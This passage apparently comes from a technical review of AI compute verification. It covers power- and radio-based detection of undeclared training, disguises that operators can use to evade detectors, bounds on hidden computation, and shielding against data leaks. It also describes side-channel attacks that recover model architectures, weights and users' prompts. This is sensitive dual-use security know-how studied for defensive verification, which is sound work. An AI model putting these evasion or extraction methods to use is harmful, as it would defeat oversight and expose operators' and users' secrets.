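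where *N* is the number of frames, *k*<sub>*j*</sub> is the frequency that the path occupies in frame *j*, *L* is the logarithm of that frequency's relative strength, and *λ* sets the penalty for jumping. A drifting beat scores well because the path can follow it. The irregular fluctuations of inference score poorly because no smooth path stays on strong frequencies for long.

The method caught at least 95% of five-minute periods in 43 of 46 settings, which covered eight types of disguise at various strengths. Only one type, making the training steps very uneven, largely defeated it, and the strongest version hid 73% of five-minute periods. Longer observation gave the verifier more evidence, so it could flag 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched.

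With this disguise, the model learns less from the same amount of computation, although the chips run just as fast. In trials on a small language model, Kimpson and colleagues needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or about 80% more after adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise. An operator would therefore need nearly twice the chips or nearly twice the time. That would deter many commercial operators, but a government that badly wanted a particular model might accept it. Nobody knows whether a model thousands of times larger would need the same proportion of extra computation.

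The method detects a rhythm that loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including inference requests arriving in regular waves and a power controller switching back and forth. Even detectors that combined several measures misclassified each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

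Batteries can make training harder to detect by smoothing out the regular rise and fall in its power draw. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. When storage is built into the rack, the verifier's meter may have to go inside the rack as well, which would remove much of the appeal of monitoring from the edge of the site.

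All these figures come from a computer model. The part that models training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against data from a real data center, because operators keep that data private. The false-alarm rate is therefore the least certain of their results.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether power measurements taken from even further away, on the public electricity grid, could reveal undeclared chips. Sixteen hidden H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as about 20 American households. In a sample of 796 buildings that each averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six used power that steadily. The method would miss chips behind the meter of a much larger business, so Parshall recommends random inspections for those cases. Parshall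 also reports that the rhythm of training is detectable from the grid, which broadly agrees with Kimpson and colleagues, but the supporting analysis is in an appendix that Parshall says AI wrote, so it needs independent confirmation.

### What the tests leave out

The four detectors differ in what they measure and in what an alarm would prove:

| Study | Signal | Tested on | Detector learns from | Hardest case | Meaning of an alarm |
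|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the GPU itself, once a second | One to eight GPUs, nine models | Labeled training, inference and other work | 43% accuracy on LoRA disguised with knowledge of the classifier | Training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million readings a second | One GPU, 17 language models | Labeled training, inference and other work | 48–88% of diluted LoRA detected, or 98–100% with the added rule | Training |
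| Kimpson | Supply current, 200,000 readings a second | One GPU, one small language model | Declared work only | All 188 hidden episodes missed with a faulty reference | Undeclared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, at least two readings a second | Simulation | Simulated declared work, to set the threshold | 27% of five-minute periods detected, or 87% of runs within a day | A rhythm like that of training |

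None of these detectors measures how much hidden computation might fit within a given power reading. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this question.

Amodo Design provided the GPU for both experiments that used an external probe. Each experiment used a single GPU, a card with its own supply cable. In NVIDIA's current racks, a probe placed where a tray connects to the shared power rail would pick up signals from four GPUs and two CPUs at once. Neither study tested whether the method works when signals overlap like this.

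Larger training runs may be easier to recognize in other ways. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts, because a lone GPU never has to wait for others. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, but their largest test used eight, while developers train the biggest models on thousands.

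The models were also small. Kimpson's had 168 million parameters, and the largest that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion. Kimpson's declared work was one model doing three things. A commercial operator might serve dozens of models to users whose demands change by the hour, and every permitted activity would have to be in the reference. Each addition widens the range of behavior that counts as normal, and could make hidden training harder to detect. Kimpson did not test how quickly this happens.

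The most serious gap is that only Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study a detector and try again over several rounds. In the last round, some of the new disguises escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. Nobody has tried this against Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule or Kimpson's detector. Kimpson's tests also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that was hardest to detect in both earlier studies.

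## Calculated limits on hidden computation and hidden data

An operator may still be able to hide computation or data even if every sensor works and nobody has tampered with it or faked its readings, because different jobs can produce the same reading and no shield blocks every signal. One calculation from 2026 estimates how much computation could be hidden from an untampered power meter, and another estimates how much data could leak out of shielded racks.

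### Why one power reading fits many workloads

Workload classifiers try to identify what kind of job a chip is running. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham ask how much computation it has done. They describe a chip's power draw as

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation costs, and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead, meaning the power the chip draws for everything else, such as current leakage and cooling. If *r* were a constant, the verifier could subtract the overhead, divide by *r* and get the answer.

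But *r* depends on the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number), the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and its supply voltage. The operator controls all four, and a power meter cannot separate their effects. A job with many low-energy operations can draw the same power as a job with a few high-energy ones.

The researchers measured this effect on an NVIDIA A100. Operations on 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible used the most energy, at 19.5 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Multiplying 8-bit zeros used the least, at 0.786 picojoules, about 25 times less. Changing the number format alone altered the energy used by a factor of 13.5, changing the values by a factor of nearly two, and changing where the chip stored them by about 4%.

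Energy use gives a much better estimate of computation when the operator is honest. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes an estimator for a small single-board computer that uses readings of power and memory activity. Its average error was 4.5% on simulated training jobs not used to calibrate it. But every job used the same 32-bit format, so the test did not vary number format, which had the largest effect on the A100, and none of the jobs was designed to fool the estimator.

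### An energy limit and a spare-capacity limit

Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate the most hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out. Over a period of observation, the chip uses a total energy of

*E* = *r*<sub>d</sub>*N*<sub>d</sub> + *r*<sub>h</sub>*N*<sub>h</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>

Here *N*<sub>d</sub> and *N*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*<sub>d</sub> and *r*<sub>h</sub> are the average energy each uses per operation, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead energy. The verifier knows only *E* and *N*<sub>d</sub>.

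An honest operator's declared work might cost anything from *r*<sub>min</sub> to *r*<sub>max</sub> per operation, so the verifier can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds what the most expensive honest run would use. A cheating operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and spends the difference on hidden work. Dividing that spare energy by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives the energy limit:

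*β*<sub>energy</sub> = [*h*(*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) + Δ*E*<sub>0</sub>/*N*<sub>max</sub>] / *r*<sub>h,min</sub>

*N*<sub>max</sub> is the number of operations the chip could perform in the period at full speed in the declared number format. The declared work uses a share *h* = *N*<sub>d</sub>/*N*<sub>max</sub> of that capacity. Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy, and *r*<sub>h,min</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could use.

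Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work leaves at most a share 1 − *h* of the period free. If hidden operations run *γ* times as fast as declared ones, because they use a shorter number format, the spare-capacity limit is

*β*<sub>capacity</sub> = (1 − *h*)*γ*

The bound on hidden computation, *β*, is the smaller of the two limits. It is a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format, so it can exceed 1 when hidden operations run faster than declared ones.

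For example, a chip that could perform 100 operations in the period might declare 50, so *h* is 0.5. Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.6 units of energy, while each hidden operation uses at least 1.0 unit and runs twice as fast. The overhead is fixed, and an honest run could use up to 80 units on top of it. A cheating operator could complete the declared work with 50 units and use the other 30 for 30 hidden operations, so the energy limit is 0.3. The free half of the period has room for 100 operations at double speed, so the spare-capacity limit is 1.0. The bound is the lower of the two limits, 0.3.

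The operator also chooses how much work to declare. Declaring more work provides more spare energy but leaves less spare time. In this example, a cheating operator does best by declaring about 77% of capacity, where the two limits meet and the bound rises to 0.46. A chip fully occupied by declared work has no room for other work, so a verifier might reduce the spare capacity by keeping the chip busy with timed test calculations like those of Monfared and colleagues.

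The calculation assumes that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work actually ran. If the operator in the example skipped the declared work, all 80 units would be available for hidden operations, and the bound would rise from 0.3 to 0.8. A power meter alone cannot show whether the declared work ran or how much of the hardware's capacity it occupied. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests checking declared work by re-running random samples of it in a secure environment. Such checks could also show how much capacity the work used.

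### Results on one kind of GPU

For the A100, Kimpson, Baker and Graham assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which put its energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden work could use 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process twice as fast according to its published specifications, and add as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. They put the uncertainty in the overhead at 41.2 watts, which is the difference in power between a cold, idle card and one that had just finished heavy work, plus an allowance for meter error.

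In the worst case, declared work used 42% of capacity and the bound was 1.16. The meter therefore could not rule out hidden operations exceeding the total the chip could have performed in the declared format over the whole period. Assuming that hidden work used only 16-bit numbers reduced the bound to 0.66. The researchers argue that this assumption is realistic for training a frontier model, because training one in 8-bit integers would not work well enough. It is less convincing for hidden inference, since developers often run finished models in 8-bit formats.

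The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the least demanding declared work, the lowest overhead and the least demanding hidden work, which may be impossible together on a real chip. It also uses published peak speeds. In the study's own tests, 8-bit operations ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit ones, and using the speeds from those tests lowers the bound to 0.91.

A further experiment tested how much computation could actually be hidden. It compared an honest run on values that take a lot of energy to process with a run that did the same number of declared operations on values that take less, and used the spare energy for hidden 8-bit work. The chosen test, which allowed for ordinary variation between honest runs, could not distinguish the two from the meter's readings. In the most successful version, the declared work took up 21.6% of capacity and the hidden work 41%.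 The true limit on hidden work for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The hidden arithmetic was not necessarily useful. Each hidden operation used about 0.54 picojoules, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. When the researchers measured part of a real language model processing text in an 8-bit format, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. At that rate, the spare energy in their most successful run would have been enough for hidden work of only about 0.09 of capacity. A real operator would also find it hard to serve customers using only values that take unusually little energy to process.

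### How the bound falls to 0.059

A verifier with more information can reduce the bound a great deal. Each row below keeps the conditions in the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound on hidden computation |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under matching conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model operations measured | 0.071 |
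| The chip was loaded and working throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold card | 0.059 |

Lowering the bound from 1.16 to 0.34 is the largest improvement, but it isn't possible yet. The verifier would re-run the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy. To compare the results, it must also know where the operator's chip stored its data and how fast the chip's clock was running, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage and so uses more energy per operation. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. The chip might report its clock speed in a way the operator can't forge, the operator might agree to lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it, but none of these methods is ready for use.

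The same work also uses slightly different amounts of energy when re-run on different hardware. The researchers assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, after finding that measurements on three other A100s agreed to within 2–3%. If the verifier had to use another manufacturer's chips and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The step to 0.071 rests on an assumption about the operator's aims, which the verifier cannot observe. The researchers measured two arrangements of a block from one language model, and they do not claim that all useful computation is as demanding. Most of the remaining uncertainty at 0.059 comes from the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could halve the bound to about 0.03.

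All the energy measurements came from the GPU's own counter, which the researchers trusted for their experiments. An external meter would also register losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty. The researchers could not control the clock, so they did not measure how far an operator could exploit it. The calculation uses only the total energy. Real chips cannot change their power draw arbitrarily, so a detailed recording over time might let a verifier rule out some hidden work that the total allows.

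*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives no bound for a whole site, where the operator could spread declared work across chips in whatever way hides the most computation. If the A100 figures applied to Meta's 83,000 GPUs, a bound of 0.059 would allow hidden work equal to the full capacity of about 4,900 GPUs, roughly half the smallest violation Baker considered serious. A bound of 0.34 would allow hidden work equal to the capacity of about 28,000 GPUs, nearly three times that violation.

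### How much data can leave a shielded enclosure

Hidden computation is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. They acknowledge that the taps would not directly prevent undeclared work, but aim to make it infeasible to smuggle the results out through those cables. An operator might then try to send data by another physical route.

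In its May 2026 survey of side channels, MIRI collected experiments and estimates for such routes:

| Route | Data rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second at close range, 100 through 15 cm of concrete | Experiment |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kilobits per second over 0.7 m, 180 over 6 m | Experiment with special transmitters |
| Vibrations through solid metal | 17 megabits per second through 63.5 mm of steel | Experiment with special transmitters |
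| Power cables | 1 kilobit per second using software alone | Experiment |
| Power cables | Several megabits per second with a hidden modem | Estimate from existing products |
| Electrical signals through cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second | Estimate |
| Slow magnetic fields through a metal cage | 40 bits per second over 1.5 m | Experiment |

MIRI does not try to stop every leak. It aims to hold hidden communication to a few kilobits per second, which it expects to be far cheaper. To calculate what that requires, it uses the Shannon-Hartley theorem:

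*C* = *B* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + SNR)

*C* is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which anyone can send data reliably over a channel. *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A wider band lets a sender transmit more separate pulses per second, and a stronger signal lets the receiver distinguish more levels in each pulse.

In MIRI's example, a hidden transmitter has 1 gigahertz of bandwidth, and the verifier has reduced the signal-to-noise ratio to −62 decibels, so the signal has about 0.00000063 times the power of the noise. The logarithm of 1.00000063 to base 2 is about 0.00000091, and multiplying by a billion hertz gives about 910 bits per second. Under those conditions, the operator could not exceed this rate by improving the coding.

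When the signal is this weak, the maximum rate is almost proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. If the verifier achieved −52 decibels instead of −62, the limit would be about 9,100 bits per second. A limit of 5 kilobits per second would require about −55 decibels. The theorem is reliable, but it is uncertain whether a verifier can achieve such a ratio on every route at once.

### Shields, noise and power cables

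The verifier can lower the ratio by blocking the signal or adding noise. By MIRI's figures, one millimeter of mild steel would weaken an 800-megahertz signal by more than 1,000 decibels, so almost all the leakage would come through gaps. Some existing secure enclosures weaken signals by about 100 decibels between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. That standard is much harder to meet for AI racks because their enclosure needs openings for air, coolant, power and optical fiber. MIRI suggests routing all four through passages with at least two right-angle bends.

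Inside the enclosure, jammers would fill the relevant frequencies with unpredictable noise. The verifier could still listen for hidden transmitters by briefly pausing the jammers or by subtracting their noise, which it knows exactly. In experiments with ordinary radios, subtraction has removed 39 decibels of jamming, cutting its power by a factor of about 8,000. The operator can't subtract the noise because it can't predict it, and a transmitter strong enough to overcome the noise risks detection by the verifier's sensors. However, the noise could disturb radio sensors that guard against tampering.

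Power cables are harder to secure because they have to carry electricity into the enclosure. High-security filters remove fast signals but typically let through slow ones, up to several thousand hertz. If 10 kilohertz of bandwidth remains open and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry up to 10 kilobits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit rises to about 67 kilobits per second. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, so the total could be between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second, far above the target. MIRI expects that continuous jamming could reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kilobits per second, most of a 5-kilobit-per-second allowance.

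MIRI estimates that the parts for each group of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. A site with 83,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks would have about 144 such groups, so the parts would cost roughly $5 million to $22 million. The estimate assumes mass production, and the cost of the filters is the most uncertain because manufacturers now make them largely by hand. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time.

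The defense is a design based on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting it. It also assumes that the verifier has considered every route data could take, and the calculated limits don't cover a person carrying a memory stick out of the building.

An operator could also hide data in permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would rewrite the technical labels on each packet of data and even out its timing, so that neither could carry a hidden message. The device would not rewrite the text that users send to a model, so hidden instructions could still enter with ordinary requests. This would be possible even if the verifier later re-ran samples of the work to check that the answers leaving the site were genuine.

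### What fits into five kilobits per second

Whether a small leak matters depends on what the operator wants to move. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, sending it would take just over three and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

The same leak carries 54 megabytes a day. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second. At around six bytes a word, it could carry about 100 words of plain English a second, or nine million a day, even without compression. An operator could run a forbidden model inside the enclosure and send out its answers, provided the model was already there. A day's leak could also carry some training results, such as those from LoRA training, which might produce 27 million two-byte numbers, or 54 megabytes.

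Joint training across enclosures needs far more data than this limit allows, and MIRI considers a few kilobits per second useless for the usual method. The limit therefore prevents some kinds of hidden work but barely affects others. Cankaya's list of questions still to be tested includes what an operator could achieve in practice at a given leak rate.

The limit also has to apply to the whole site. If 144 enclosures each held a copy of the same 70-gigabyte model and leaked 5 kilobits per second, the operator could send a different part of the model from each one. Together they would leak 720 kilobits per second, enough to send the whole model in nine days.

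In Cankaya's design, computers that the verifier controls would examine model weights and customer data inside the operator's building. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from these computers could matter, so they need much stricter shielding than the operator's servers, where the verifier can tolerate some leakage. The verifier's computers might fill only three racks, so it would be practical to guard them far more closely than an entire data center.

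## Experiments on recovering secrets from the signals sensors collect

A verifier that measures only current, radio waves or sound never receives the operator's model or its customers' messages, but its recordings may still reveal something about both. A sensor good enough to recognize a workload also picks up details of how that workload runs. The verifier could study the recordings for its own benefit, and so could anyone who broke into its archive, as hackers broke into Verkada's cameras. Most of the evidence comes from computer security research, which assumes that a spy has to get a sensor close to the target. Under a monitoring agreement, the operator would already have allowed a sensor there.

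A model has two parts worth stealing. Its *architecture* is the design, meaning the number, kinds and sizes of its layers of calculation. Its *weights* are the parameters it learned in training. Nobody can run a model from its architecture alone, but companies keep architectures secret, and a thief needs the architecture before trying to recover the weights.

### Model architecture

A three-dollar magnetic sensor can be enough to recover the architecture of a neural network running on a GPU. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed such a sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. A GPU finishes each step of a network before it starts the next, so the current drops sharply between steps, and different kinds of steps draw current in different patterns.

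Researchers trained a classifier on readings from 500 networks. On a Titan V card, it correctly labeled 96.8% of the readings from networks it had not seen. Other classifiers then estimated the size of each layer, and an optimization program adjusted the estimates until each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The method reconstructed the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks.

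The attacker had to know the size of the inputs and, according to Maia and colleagues, how many the GPU was processing at once. Owning the same model of GPU as the target also helped. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 card worked almost as well on another. When the researchers trained a classifier on five cards and tested it on a sixth, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%, depending on how similar the cards were.

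*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, a system that recovered neural network architectures from across a room. A GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly give off radio waves, which strengthen and weaken as the chip reads and writes memory. Each kind of layer uses memory in its own pattern. The researchers picked up these waves at 5 gigahertz with an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. The receiver took 8 million readings a second, which they reduced to 10,000 a second.

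In tests on five consumer graphics cards and 260 architectures that it had not encountered in training, ModelSpy identified the type of layer correctly 97.6% of the time and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right, usually from one meter away. A recording took about an eighth of a second on average. In tests on one of the cards, concrete, wood and glass walls made little difference, but accuracy in identifying layers fell to about 87% at five meters and 42% at seven.

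ModelSpy worked without being given the size or number of the inputs. However, it can only recognize kinds of layers that were in its training data, and its accuracy averaged about 70% when the attacked card was from a different generation than the card used for training. It reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model, fairly well. Xiao and colleagues could also see the layers of larger language models such as Llama in the signal, but did not report reconstructing those models.

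The ModelSpy researchers also applied the earlier method of Maia and colleagues to their own radio recordings. Correcting that method's reconstructions would have taken changes equal to about half the steps in each network, compared with 14% for ModelSpy. Both methods used the same recordings, so the improvement came from the analysis. Someone who keeps a recording that reveals little today may therefore be able to learn more from it in a few years, which is one reason for a verifier to collect less data.

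#### Would a slower sensor help?

Gargiulo and Kulp could still distinguish training from other work with about 95% accuracy at around 38,000 readings a second. Attacks that recover a model's architecture have used similar rates. Maia and colleagues used 47,000 readings a second, and ModelSpy used 10,000 after averaging. The comparison is rough, because ModelSpy measured memory activity instead of current, and both attacks targeted single cards running mostly small networks. But the overlap suggests that if a probe on an individual GPU samples fast enough to identify training, its readings could also reveal the architecture. Protecting the operator would then require limiting who sees the raw readings.

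A slow meter at the edge of the site is much safer. Xiao and colleagues note that a 101-layer image network finishes in about a tenth of a second on a fast card, so each reading from a meter that reads twice a second would average over the time of several complete calculations.

Radio tamper sensors may carry a similar risk. The sensor that Staat and colleagues put inside a server works between 2 and 9 gigahertz, a range that includes the frequency ModelSpy uses, and it would sit much closer to the GPU than an attacker in the corridor. Their test server had no GPU, so the experiment could not measure how much of a GPU's signal such a sensor would pick up.

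#### Decoys and background noise

Maia and colleagues tried two defenses, one of which added decoy steps whose results the network never used. The classifier still recognized every step but could not tell which were decoys, so it produced the wrong architecture. The decoys slowed the network in proportion to the work they added.

The other defense was to run an unrelated job on the GPU at the same time. Accuracy fell below 50% once the extra job took up 45% to 50% of the GPU, and a full stress test distorted the signal completely. Lighter background activity made little difference. Running the extra job uses a lot of electricity and may shorten the life of the GPU.

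Both defenses would make monitoring harder. A verifier looking for undeclared work would see the decoys or the stress test and raise an alarm. The operator could declare them, but then a hidden job might pass for a decoy.

Xiao and colleagues found that radio interference from a busy Wi-Fi access point one meter from the computer reduced ModelSpy's accuracy in identifying layers from 97% to 88%, but at two meters the interference had almost no effect. Deliberate jamming should work better, but it could disrupt nearby Wi-Fi and would have to cover a wide band, because the GPU's emissions spread over at least 5 to 6 gigahertz.

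### Model weights

Weights are much harder to recover than architecture, because a large model has billions of them and a GPU processes many at once. The usual method, *correlation power analysis*, comes from attacks on encryption. A chip uses slightly more energy when it changes more of the bits it is storing. An attacker who knows many inputs to a calculation but not the weight can predict, for each possible value of the weight, how many bits each input would change. The predictions for the correct value should rise and fall with the recorded signal, usually more closely than those for wrong values.

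The match is always faint because the chip's other activity adds noise. With *n* recordings, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√*n*. A real correlation of 0.01 would be invisible in 1,000 recordings, where chance correlations are around 0.03, but clear in 100,000, where they are around 0.003. An attack on weights therefore needs many recordings.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, used this method against Tensor Cores, the circuits in NVIDIA's chips that do most of the multiplication in large models. They placed a probe directly over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, and took 20 billion readings a second. The computer was running a network with only two layers, and they recovered all 288 weights in the first.

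The conditions favored the researchers, who knew the architecture and chose the inputs. They set some inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. Each weight was an 8-bit number, so it had only 256 possible values.

Horvath and colleagues also reduced the number of recordings needed in two ways. Earlier work had predicted the energy used by one of the GPU's many parallel calculations, but they predicted the total for a group of calculations that use the same weight at the same moment. This reduced the number from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer. They could also combine several moments when the network reused the same weight, and in one example, combining three reduced the number to about 10,000.

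#### A language model at one meter

The same researchers then pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The antenna was 100 centimeters away, behind glass. They tuned the receiver to the GPU's clock frequency, took 4 million readings a second, and made 2 million recordings by running each of 4,000 inputs 500 times.

Each result that Horvath and colleagues studied depended on eight weights, and they assumed that the attacker already knew seven. That left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. In the three attempts they report, each on a different weight, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates. Such high rankings are very unlikely by chance, so some information about the weights does reach the antenna. But only one attempt identified the weight, and they say that exploiting the leak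 is "not yet practical".

Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker who didn't know the other seven weights might have to test up to 2<sup>44</sup> possibilities, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. They think this could be feasible for someone with enough computing power if the target is a public model that a company has adapted with LoRA, because only the small set of added weights is secret. Recovering 27 million added weights would still mean testing about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, each against thousands of recordings. The attacker would also have to hold part of the calculation constant, and they expect that doing this in a language model might require something as elaborate as aiming a laser at the chip.

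The antenna revealed simpler facts much more easily. A language model runs through all its layers once for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it writes, so Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens in the radio signal. They could also see that the GPU took longer when it processed more requests together. A verifier might want this information to check the amount of inference the operator has declared, and a competitor might want it to estimate how much business the operator is doing.

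*Kraken* proposes countermeasures but does not test them. A metal shield should block the signal to a distant antenna. To counter a probe on the chip, the operator could shuffle the order of calculations or disguise intermediate results with random numbers. MIRI's shielded enclosures for AI racks would also protect against a spy outside, but not against a sensor the verifier had installed inside.

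These results are also weak evidence about the electrical current probes proposed for verification. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used takes 1/2,000 as many readings a second as the probe over the Jetson's chip. It also measures the current for an entire card, while the Jetson probe measured the field above one small part of the chip. The antenna needed only 4 million readings a second because its receiver was tuned to the GPU's clock signal, which is far too fast for the coil to record.

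### Users' text

Many recent language models are *mixtures of experts*. Some or all of their layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to just a few of them. This takes much less computation than running every token through the whole layer. Because the router's choice depends on the token and its context, a list of the experts that handled each token, called a *routing trace*, contains information about the text.

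Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, estimated how much information expert selections can carry about each token. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers. In each layer, the router picks 4 of 32 experts. There are 35,960 possible combinations, so each selection carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, and all 24 layers together carry at most 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp lowered this limit to 206 bits by accounting for routers favoring some combinations over others. The true figure is lower because the selections in different layers are related. But identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 17.6 bits, so a routing trace could easily carry enough information to do it.

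To test whether the routing traces revealed the text, researchers ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the traces. The second model recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly in new 32-token passages. A simpler decoder that decoded each token separately recovered 63.1%, so using the surrounding trace accounted for much of the improvement.

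This experiment assumes that the attacker already has the routing traces. The traces were complete, covered all 24 layers, and came from the same model that the decoder had trained on. Nuriyev and Kulp think somebody could plausibly obtain such traces from power or electromagnetic measurements, but they did not try to. When they replaced some of the experts in the traces with random ones, to imitate measurement errors or an imperfect defense, the decoder became less accurate but still recovered some of the text.

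They list but do not test several other defenses, such as dummy calculations, balancing the work between experts, and periodically changing which expert is which. They also recommend "removing or securing nearby sensors". A monitoring agreement would add sensors, so the operator's protection would depend on how well the verifier secured them.

#### Routing traces obtained by software

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, obtained routing information from a running model, but with spy software on the same machine instead of a physical sensor. The software monitored memory and other resources it shared with the model. Their main target was DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which picks 6 of 64 experts. They reconstructed 92.8% of the tokens in its answers when it ran on a CPU and 82.5% when it ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU.

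Users' prompts were harder to reconstruct because the model processes a whole prompt at once, so the spy software could measure only the total number of tokens each expert handled. For medical records that followed a known template, these totals were still enough to identify the patient's illness from 116 possibilities 99.8% of the time. For short free-form prompts, accuracy was 56.5% even when the researchers took the totals directly from the model instead of measuring them.

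The attacker needed a copy of the model to learn how its routing related to text, and had to run it for up to 193 hours to collect enough example answers. Other activity on the machine also reduced accuracy. With three other copies of the model running, the share of experts that Ding and colleagues identified correctly on the GPU fell from 94% to 68%.

A model with only four large experts leaked much less than models with 60 or more. Using fewer, more general experts may therefore protect users, though it could reduce efficiency and quality. Ding and colleagues also suggest randomizing the order in which experts run and restricting access to the GPU's detailed performance counters, but they did not test either measure. Restricting the counters would still allow some monitoring, because Rahman and Tajdari detected training from nine readings taken once a second, which are far coarser than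 the counters in *MoEcho* that record how much work each expert does.

#### Could a power sensor see the routing?

In Ding and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V2 Lite took 0.09 seconds to pass a token through 26 layers of experts, so a new set of experts started about every 3.5 milliseconds. Kimpson's probe, which measures current 200,000 times a second, would take about 700 readings in that time. The probe would therefore be fast enough, but the experts would be hard to tell apart. Those in a layer are the same size and do the same kind of calculation, so on a single GPU they should draw very similar currents.

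Large models may be more exposed because operators often spread their experts over many GPUs. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an attacker might then need to know only which GPU was active at each moment. A current probe on every GPU, which Baker and colleagues consider for estimating computation precisely, could supply that information.

Busy servers would provide some protection. A commercial GPU usually handles requests from many users together, so a burst of activity would combine tokens from many conversations. The verifier would see something like the totals that Ding and colleagues had for prompts, but mixed across users. This should make any one person's text much harder to reconstruct, although neither paper tested this. An operator serving a single sensitive customer on dedicated hardware would have less protection.

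### Keys and speech from cameras and microphones

A camera can also detect changes in a device's power use. In many devices, the power light is connected directly to the supply line, so its brightness or color changes slightly with the power the processor uses. Nassi, Iluz and colleagues used these changes to recover secret cryptographic keys from ordinary video (*Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, 2024).

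A standard camera takes about 60 frames a second, which is too slow for such an attack. But many cameras record each frame one row at a time. If the light fills the whole picture, each row becomes a separate measurement, and an iPhone 13 Pro Max can take about 60,000 of these measurements a second.

In one experiment, the researchers recovered a 256-bit signing key from a smart card by filming the light on the card reader with an internet-connected security camera 16 meters away. The security news site Hackread reports that the camera needed a direct view of the light and 65 minutes of recorded signatures. In another, they recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 by using an iPhone at close range to film the light on speakers connected to the same USB hub. Both attacks relied on weaknesses that other researchers had already found in the encryption methods. Hackread lists two remedies: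 adding a capacitor to smooth the light's power supply, or covering the light with black tape.

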